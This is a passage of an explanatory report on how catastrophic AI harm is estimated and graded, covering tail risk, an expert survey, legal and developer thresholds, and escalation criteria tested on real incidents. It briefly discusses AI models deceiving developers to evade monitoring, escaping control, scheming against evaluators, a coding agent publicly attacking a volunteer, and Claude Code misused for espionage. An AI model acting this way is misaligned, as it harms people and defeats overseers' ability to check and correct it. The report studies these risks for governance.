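Suppose a database contains 1,600 fatal incidents, the smallest with one death each, and the exponent is 1.1. The largest incident would typically have about 1,100 deaths, but in the long run, about half of all deaths come from events larger than that. The recorded average would therefore be roughly 6 deaths per incident, when the true average is 11. An analyst could record every incident perfectly and still miss almost half of the expected harm, because the events that cause it haven't happened yet. With an exponent of 1.5, the analyst would miss only about 8%.

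At an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite because each tenfold range of sizes adds at least as much expected harm as the one below it. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so the average is finite in practice, but it depends almost entirely on that ceiling. With an exponent of 0.5 and a ceiling of 8 billion, half of all events kill fewer than four people, yet the average is about 179,000 deaths.

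Exponents this low do occur. Aaron Clauset's study of wars between states, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), implies an exponent of about 0.5 for battle deaths in large wars. An earlier study of terrorism by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), implies about 1.4. Nobody has enough data to say whether AI harms follow a power law or, if they do, what the exponent would be.

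Even with data, the estimate would be rough. An exponent of 1.1 estimated from 50 events has a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.4. At the low end the average harm is infinite, while at the high end the worst 1% of events cause 27% of the harm. Fitting a curve also means assuming that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. This may be reasonable for computer worms, which can spread to ten machines or ten million, but a curve fitted to voice-cloning scams can't be used to estimate the chance of a pandemic, because scams don't grow into pandemics.

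### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that people with limited data about how strongly the climate responds to emissions must assign some probability to extreme warming, and that this probability shrinks slowly as the warming gets worse. If welfare losses grow fast enough with warming, the expected loss has no limit. A cost-benefit analysis would then depend almost entirely on outcomes nobody has observed.

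As a simplified example, let welfare be −1/c, where c is people's income as a fraction of today's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that income falls to a tenth, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. The first case lowers expected welfare by about 0.1 (1% of 10), and so does the second (0.1% of 100). Each further case lowers it by about another 0.1, and because the series never ends, the total expected loss has no limit.

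William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and welfare falls without limit as income approaches zero. If the worst outcome is only finitely bad, the expected loss is finite too. In the example, stopping when income reaches a millionth gives an expected loss of about 0.6. Nordhaus also objected that a society which took the infinite result literally would spend almost everything to avoid a minute risk of ruin, and we don't treat the risk from asteroids that way.

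Nordhaus seems right that an infinite answer reflects the formula more than the climate. But Weitzman's practical worry remains, since the finite answer still depends on where the analyst puts the limit. An analyst who stopped at a thousandth instead of a millionth would calculate half the loss, and no observation could show which limit is correct. A severity scale with an open-ended top class has the same problem, because anyone calculating an expected harm has to decide how bad "catastrophic" can get.

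### The Delphi survey

When incident records contain so little about rare catastrophes, another option is to ask people who study them. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt in this report to do this for separate AI risks. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and other organizations. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

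The first round took place in September 2025, and the experts could revise their answers in October and November. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, but each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Each expert divided the 100 percentage points for a risk twice, once for each of two scenarios covering the five years to 2030. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organizations continue as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of this scenario short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

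These are the five risks with the highest average severity, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic:

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
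| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

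These numbers are very high by industrial safety standards. A 21.5% chance in five years is equivalent to about once in 21 years, while the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people at a major industrial site is once in 5,000 years. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey's catastrophes include a $100 billion loss as well as a million deaths.

The experts gave environmental harm a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, according to the trade publication PPC Land, yet the tracker found only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. The two differ partly because the survey's definition includes the energy that data centres use and the carbon footprint of their hardware. This damage builds up gradually, so no single day's emissions would be reported as an incident. The experts could still be wrong, and there were only 34 of them, but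 the lack of incidents is weak evidence against their estimate.

The surveyed experts also judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, and the information, finance and national security sectors to be the most exposed. They gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### How an average hides the tail

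Dangerous capabilities and false information, the first and last rows of the table, have almost the same average, 3.49 and 3.44, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. A reader who saw only the averages would treat the two as equally serious. Competitive dynamics has the same average as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is almost five percentage points lower.

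To see how this can happen, take two invented risks with similar figures:

| Severity class | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | 3% | 3% |
| 2, Minor | 17% | 13% |
| 3, Substantial | 29% | 34% |
| 4, Severe | 30% | 37% |
| 5, Catastrophic | 21% | 13% |
| Average class | 3.49 | 3.44 |

Risk A is more likely to be catastrophic but also more likely to be minor, and these nearly cancel out in the average. The average also treats every step between classes as equal. Suppose instead that a substantial event kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million. Risk A then has about 2.1 million expected deaths and Risk B about 1.3 million, a difference of about 60%, although their average classes differ by about 1%.

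Average severity can also understate the effect of mitigation. Across the 24 risks, it fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points, about half a class at most. But for dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe fell by nearly half, from 21.5% to 12%. A minister who looked only at average severity might decide that the measures weren't worthwhile.

A list of separate probabilities doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks tended to happen together, for example because one dangerous system caused several of them, that chance could be much lower. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined chance, and they warn against inferring it from their results.

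### Should anyone believe the experts' tail estimates?

Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. We can check a weather forecaster's 20% forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about 20% of those days, but these experts have no such record for AI catastrophes.

The answers may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than others in their field, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters" did. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

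Averaging across a panel can raise the figure further. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 10.8%, although nearly everyone thinks the risk is small. The survey's published probabilities are averages of this kind, and Saeri and colleagues say the experts disagreed most about what probability to assign to the catastrophic class.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But one of those tournaments required about 800 million deaths, while the survey's threshold is 1 million. If deaths follow a power law with exponent a, raising the threshold 800 times divides the probability by 800ᵃ. With an exponent of 0.7, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths becomes a 0.2% chance of 800 million. With an exponent of 1, it becomes 0.03%. Both results are within the tournaments' range.

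The two sets of numbers may be consistent, but neither confirms the other. The 21.5% also covers financial and political catastrophes, which probably account for much of it, and it applies to one risk, not to AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose test, because a forecast of 2.2% would pass it as well as one of 21.5%.

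If the experts are right about dangerous capabilities, there is a 78.5% chance that this risk causes no catastrophe by 2030, so waiting until then won't settle whether they are right. Five years without a catastrophe from any of the surveyed risks would be somewhat stronger evidence against the survey as a whole, because it includes so many risks, but only if they are fairly independent.

The estimates are most useful for comparing risks within the survey, because the same kind of bias probably affects all the answers. Even then, the intervals overlap. Readers can reasonably conclude that the panel is more worried about catastrophe from dangerous capabilities than from false information, but the difference between dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) is too small to justify ranking one above the other.

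### The chance that the argument is flawed

Some people would respond to these doubts by looking for a technical argument that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain the trouble with this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses safety arguments about the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator. When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, that is the probability if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

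P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

An argument can be flawed because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. American weapon designers expected Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had treated as practically inert, took part in the reaction.

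Suppose an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total chance of catastrophe, whatever the argument's conclusion.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 91,000 |
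| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

Possible flaws in the argument hardly matter for the first two rows. In the last row, accounting for them makes the estimated probability of catastrophe 10,000 times higher than the argument claims. Refining the calculation from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the overall probability by only about 10%, so the effort would be better spent checking for flaws.

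Any safety argument might be flawed, but how much that adds to the risk depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. For a new kind of toaster, that chance is practically zero, since we have plenty of other reasons to think toasters are harmless, so the method doesn't make everything look dangerous. For a new AI system with untested abilities, there may be few other reasons to think it is safe. The method's weakness is that somebody has to estimate this chance too, and it may be no easier to estimate than the original risk.

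A flawed argument can also overstate a danger. An expert might use one to estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 1%. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly and could rise a great deal, so correcting very small estimates nearly always raises them.

Adding an independent second argument helps more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 100, the flaws add only 1 in 100 million to the overall risk. In practice, the flaws are usually related. Two teams that test an AI system with the same methods may both miss a dangerous behaviour, and their agreement would then be little stronger evidence than one team's result.

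## Where do laws and developers draw the line for catastrophic harm?

Governments have to decide which AI disasters developers must prepare for, even though nobody can reliably estimate the chance of the rarest ones. Several have written a harm threshold into law, and a developer has extra duties if its model could cause harm beyond it or has already done so. The largest developers also set their own thresholds, at which they promise stronger safeguards.

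Three American states use almost the same threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's equivalent is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose final amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

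The European Union's AI Act sets one threshold for incidents that companies must report and another for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties on those risks. The OECD's definitions, which impose no legal duties, rank incidents by severity.

| Threshold | What counts | How the conditions combine | Must harm have happened? |
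|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people (intensity and breadth), more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (scale) | People or money, and a single incident, and one of three kinds of model behaviour | No |
| The same states, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, a model that deceives its developer | Any one | Yes, except for deception |
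| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment (intensity), disruption of critical infrastructure (intensity and reversibility), breach of fundamental-rights law | Any one, but a disruption must be serious and irreversible | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market, ability to spread at scale (mainly breadth) | Both, and the risk must come from high-impact capabilities | No |
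| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Any one | Yes |
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | Death, or serious forms of the same harms | Any one | Yes |
| OECD, "AI disaster" | Disruption that may exceed a community's capacity to cope | A serious incident, and such disruption | Yes |

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The three state laws share a definition with several parts. Leaving out some exceptions, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to an outcome of this form:

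(more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion lost) and (a single incident) and (weapons help, or unsupervised crime, or escape from control)

Weapons help means expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Unsupervised crime means the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Escape from control means the model evades the control of its developer or user.

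The last bracket excludes many cases. The power-grid failure described earlier, in which 60 people die and businesses lose $8 billion, is outside the definition if an ordinary malfunction caused it, no matter how many people it kills. A model's attack on a hospital network may also be outside the definition if a criminal supervises every step, because the model isn't acting unsupervised or evading its user. The attack would count if the same model did the same damage alone.

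The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate incidents. If a model causes 100 separate accidents that each kill 40 people, 4,000 people die but no incident reaches the threshold. Whether harm reaches the threshold can depend on where one incident ends and the next begins, and the laws don't define "incident".

California and New York both started with a higher casualty threshold. A draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original law covered "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. Amendments replaced this term with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*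 (2026).

The final laws kept the draft's financial threshold of $1 billion but halved the victim threshold from 100 to 50. This raised the implied value per victim from about $10 million, the same as the American military standard, to about $20 million. The laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 serious injuries would exceed the threshold but 50 deaths would not.

Lost share value doesn't count as damage. If an attack destroys $200 million worth of data and cuts the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. Duration and reversibility don't matter either. A fire that destroys $900 million worth of irreplaceable paintings falls below the threshold, while $1.1 billion of fully repairable damage meets it.

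Everything above the threshold, from 51 injuries to human extinction, belongs to one top class. SB 53 allows but does not require developers to set several tiers in their own safety frameworks. It also requires a state department to advise every year on updating the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. The size of the harm matters much less for these reports, and a single injury is enough if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

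Theft of the weights alone is not on the list of critical safety incidents. If somebody copies a dangerous model onto a public website, the developer has no duty under this definition to report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then it may be impossible to delete every copy. Gomez and colleagues, by contrast, would escalate the theft immediately.

### Serious incidents and disasters

The EU's threshold for a serious incident is much lower. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, one death or one case of serious harm to health is enough. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the term in September. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), its examples of serious harm include life-threatening illness, conditions that require a hospital stay, and temporary or permanent impairment of the body. An incident can therefore count as serious even if the patient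 recovers completely.

Infrastructure is different because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Suppose an AI system cuts off a city's water for five days before engineers restore it in full. The disruption may be serious, but it doesn't meet this test if nothing about it is permanent. If one resident dies for lack of water, the failure qualifies under the heading for deaths. Under Article 7, the Commission also considers reversibility when deciding which uses of AI to regulate.

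Read literally, the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers breaches of fundamental-rights law even if they aren't serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes the article in full, and the word "serious" qualifies harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not infringements of rights. If a hiring program unlawfully rejected one woman because of her religion, that could qualify. It would then be in the same category as a plane crash, because the definition has no higher one.

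The OECD's ladder includes a grade for disasters. In the paper by Perset and Aranda, a serious incident has nearly the same definition as in the EU, and an AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The threshold therefore depends on where the incident happens. If faulty software closes a hospital for a month, an island with only one hospital may be unable to cope, while a city with twenty could send the patients elsewhere. This is sensible if the grade decides who needs outside help, but an assessor has to know what resources the community has as well as what went wrong.

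### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a threshold for deaths or financial losses. Under the definition, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

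In Commitment 4 of the Code, the European Commission asks developers to specify which systemic risks they would accept and then decide whether to go ahead with a model. Some risks are on a fixed list. To decide which other risks to examine, developers consider several factors. According to a summary by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, these include whether harm could arrive faster than anyone could respond and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The factors don't set a limit on how much harm is acceptable.

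According to CSET, developers must set measurable tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, but they largely decide for themselves what level is acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a template with example wording. Its unacceptable tier for cyber offence is a model that can carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication on its own. This tier is based on a model's abilities, whereas the American threshold is based on the amount of harm.

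### How developers define severe harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code with safety frameworks from five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three of these frameworks set their severity thresholds in quite different ways.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If we read these as at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, they are 40 and 200 times the American states' thresholds. If an AI carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and killed 500 people, the harm would be catastrophic under California law but not severe by OpenAI's definition.

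OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if the potential harm is large, plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with earlier tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden harm, such as an attack that stops all card payments for a week, can qualify even if people can repair it. A slow harm must be beyond remedy, so gradual mass unemployment could cost trillions of dollars and still fall outside the framework if governments could reverse it.

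OpenAI then divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new routes. The levels differ in how the harm could come about, not in how severe it is, because both use the same definition of severe harm.

Anthropic, which replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could give significant help, even to groups with expertise and money, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. COVID-19 gives CB-2 a rough reference point for scale, with more than 7 million reported deaths, about 140,000 times the 50-person threshold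 in the state laws. CB-1 has no comparable reference point, although the damage must still be potentially catastrophic.

Google DeepMind has not set a firm threshold for severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the company's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind did not define severe harm in that argument. Elsewhere, its staff describe severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and say that society should decide which harms are severe.

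A company can reasonably decline to settle this question for everyone, but the reviewers point out that society hasn't settled it either, and that nobody can check a safety claim without knowing which harms it covers. They had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. This is much clearer than DeepMind's description, though "100 to 1,000 deaths" doesn't make clear whether an incident with 300 deaths counts.

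### What a capability level assumes

All three developers decide when to add safeguards mainly by testing what a model can do. Capability levels are useful because developers can test them before anyone is hurt, for example by asking a model to plan a virus experiment or break into a practice network. Developers can't test how many people would die if criminals had the model.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". One reason it is imperfect is that harm also depends on who has the model. Suppose n groups try to make a deadly weapon each year, and each independently has a chance s of success. The yearly chance of at least one success is

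1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a model raises s, each group's yearly chance of success, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, tests would put it at the same capability level wherever it is used. With five groups trying, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.005% to 0.5%. With 500, it rises from 0.5% to 39%. A developer that uses only the capability level assumes that the number of attackers, and the defences against them, will stay within some range. It also assumes that the test reveals everything the model can do. That assumption would fail for models that deceive their evaluators, which Raman and colleagues cover in a case study.

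Another assumption, which DeepMind's argument depends on, is that a model below the level can't do severe harm. The company claims that a model with hidden goals would need both stealth that matches the best humans' and an understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm. It uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Part of the support for the claim about stealth is that ordinary oversight has usually stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

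The reviewers looked for severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Both companies had access to an important system, and ordinary checks failed even though nobody was hiding anything.

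Whether these cases refute DeepMind depends on what it means by severe harm, which it doesn't define. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. Both losses are far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. DeepMind could therefore reply that severe harm means something much larger, but it would have to say how much larger.

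The reviewers also used carmakers' three risk ratings to consider how strong the evidence for safety should be. Severity is high, since the subject is severe harm. Exposure could also be high, because "internal deployment" might mean use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Controllability is uncertain, because a deceptive model might get around oversight. The reviewers concluded that the evidence therefore needs to be strong, and that DeepMind had not published such an analysis.

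A developer that tests at intervals assumes its models won't cross a level between tests. DeepMind uses alert thresholds below its critical levels as a buffer. The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities being tested, since a model that understands its situation is also a better product. They want developers to state which observations would invalidate a safety argument.

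### A sharp number or a broad description

Here is how five imaginary events compare with three of the thresholds, assuming that each involves a frontier model:

| Event | "Catastrophic" in the three states | "Serious incident" in the EU | "Severe harm" for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid-control system malfunctions and 60 people die | No | Yes | No |
| A model working alone steals $3 billion from a bank | Yes | Probably | No |
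| A criminal supervises a model's attack on hospitals and 200 people die | Probably not | Probably | No |
| A bank's model unlawfully refuses 40,000 people loans because of their ethnicity | No | Yes | No |
| Terrorists use a model's expert help to release a virus that kills 10,000 people | Yes | Probably | Yes |

OpenAI's definition separates these events by size alone, and the state laws separate them mostly by cause. The EU's definition covers nearly all of them, which is useful for a regulator who wants to hear about failures early. But the label "serious incident" doesn't distinguish the refused loans from the virus.

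A numerical threshold is useful because people can check whether it has been met. After a disaster, a court can count the dead and add up the damage, and two courts would probably agree. A company can also tell from the law that 40,000 refused loans don't count as catastrophic harm, whereas the meaning of "significant impact" is unclear until a regulator or court interprets it.

A numerical threshold is less clear-cut before the event, however, when a developer has to decide whether to take precautions. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 casualties but sets no minimum likelihood, so two developers using the same threshold could disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is material.

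Numbers joined by "or" also leave a gap just below each limit. An incident that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $700 million worth of property is not catastrophic in any of the three states, though it may be worse than one that injures 51 and destroys nothing. A legislature could close this gap by adding the fractions:

people ÷ 50 + dollars ÷ 1 billion

The incident scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, and anything above 1 would count. This method is still easy to check, but it makes the exchange rate of $20 million per victim explicit, which a legislature might prefer to avoid. It also cannot score discrimination or a rigged election, because neither has an agreed unit.

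Lowering the thresholds would cover more moderate harm, but developers would have to assess many more scenarios with the same care, and might give less attention to the worst. It may be better to set different thresholds for different duties. The state laws already do this in part, since one injury can trigger a report while planning duties concern harm to more than 50 people.

### Graded thresholds for intolerable risk

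At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Raman and colleagues wrote their proposal to help companies and governments keep such promises. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable misuse by what AI models could do. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms that build up through ordinary use, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. The proposal also covers toxic content, manipulation, deception, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight.

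One recommendation is that developers estimate both the severity and the likelihood of each outcome, then decide which combinations are intolerable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly argues that tiers should reflect expected harm, because defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Developers would still test capabilities, but they would use the results to estimate risk.

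Raman and colleagues also want developers to distinguish "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing a model with a suitable base case. If developers compare each model only with its predecessor, they could call a 20% increase in the chance of a successful attack minimal every time, but after ten such increases the chance would be about six times as high. SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers.

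Estimates of rare disasters are very uncertain, so Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. They don't set explicit red lines or a standard severity scale, but we can see how graded thresholds would work with invented numbers. Suppose a regulator tolerates accidents with 50 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, requires accidents with 100 times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer, and multiplies every estimate by ten for safety:

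| Deaths | Highest tolerable yearly chance | Developer's estimate | Estimate with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Tolerable |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 | Intolerable |
| 500,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 million | Tolerable |

The model would pass every test without the margin, but with it the model fails in the middle row, so the developer has to reduce that risk or find better evidence that it is already lower. A single threshold at 50 deaths would have missed this, because the model passes there even with the margin. The estimates are the weak point. Comparing "1 in 300,000" with a precise limit is of little use if the developer can't defend that figure with evidence, so Raman and colleagues advise supplementing such numbers with qualitative assessments.

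## How well do the scales grade AI incidents that have happened?

A threshold that seems sensible can still miss incidents it should catch. Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria for international escalation against ten documented incidents. They say nobody had tested such criteria on real cases before.

These are the criteria, in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No existing law excludes the area, as some laws exclude military uses.
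3. The incident involves AI help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control. If so, it escalates at once.
4. It shares a cause with earlier incidents. If so, the assessor grades the whole group together.
5. It has done a recognised kind of harm, in severity class 4 or 5 out of five.
6. Countries have to coordinate to contain it.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
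8. It was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries.

"Escalate" means countries need to act together, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked which outcome the criteria would have produced, at which step, and from what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

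| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok deepfakes | Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors, without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook leak | Security researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
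| Psychological harm from chatbots | Users of several companies' chatbots showed signs of serious mental illness, with reports of hospital stays and deaths | Escalate |
| Attack on a programmer | A coding agent looked up and publicly criticised a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped an alleged terrorist plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
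| Military targeting | Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| School shooting | OpenAI allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations but did not warn the authorities before he attacked a school | Discard |
| Russian influence campaign | Russian military intelligence paid for fake news articles and videos made with AI | Escalate |
| Pravda network | More than 280 websites planted pro-Kremlin disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

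A discarded incident can still be serious. The school shooting was discarded because AI could have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it, and the military case because existing laws exclude such uses. The ricin plot was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. If investigators found that a model had helped to make the poison, that alone would move the case from the lowest outcome to the highest, because the third criterion would escalate it at once.

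Gomez and colleagues concluded that the criteria work reliably for sudden, individually severe incidents in which AI's role is clear. The espionage case fits this description and escalated immediately. But the test is better evidence about where the criteria fail than about where they work, because few of the other nine cases resemble the espionage case, the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, and the people who judged the results had also written the criteria.

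### Several 3s and no 4

At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a rate that would produce a million in just over six days. Gomez and colleagues thought a single such image might be in severity class 2 or 3.

For the chatbot case, they cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. For any one conversation, it may be impossible to say whether the person would have been better off without the chatbot.

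Regulators treated both cases as severe, yet neither reached class 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored 3 in several.

Part of the trouble is that the anchors don't describe these harms. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity had no clear place on the scale. In the version Saeri and colleagues used for their Delphi survey, the closest category for the Grok images is toxic content, where MIT FutureTech starts class 4 at "large-scale coordinated attacks". The Grok users were not coordinated, but thousands of people acting separately can humiliate as many victims as an organised campaign, so coordination seems a poor test of how bad the result is. In the physical harm category, class 4 starts at 100 deaths, so a few deaths linked to chatbots would be class 3. The new categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* should help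 with such cases.

The scale also ignores who the victims are. A fake sexual image of a child does more harm than one of an adult, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is more dangerous for someone with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues want assessors to adjust severity for how vulnerable the victims are. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information to grade incidents.

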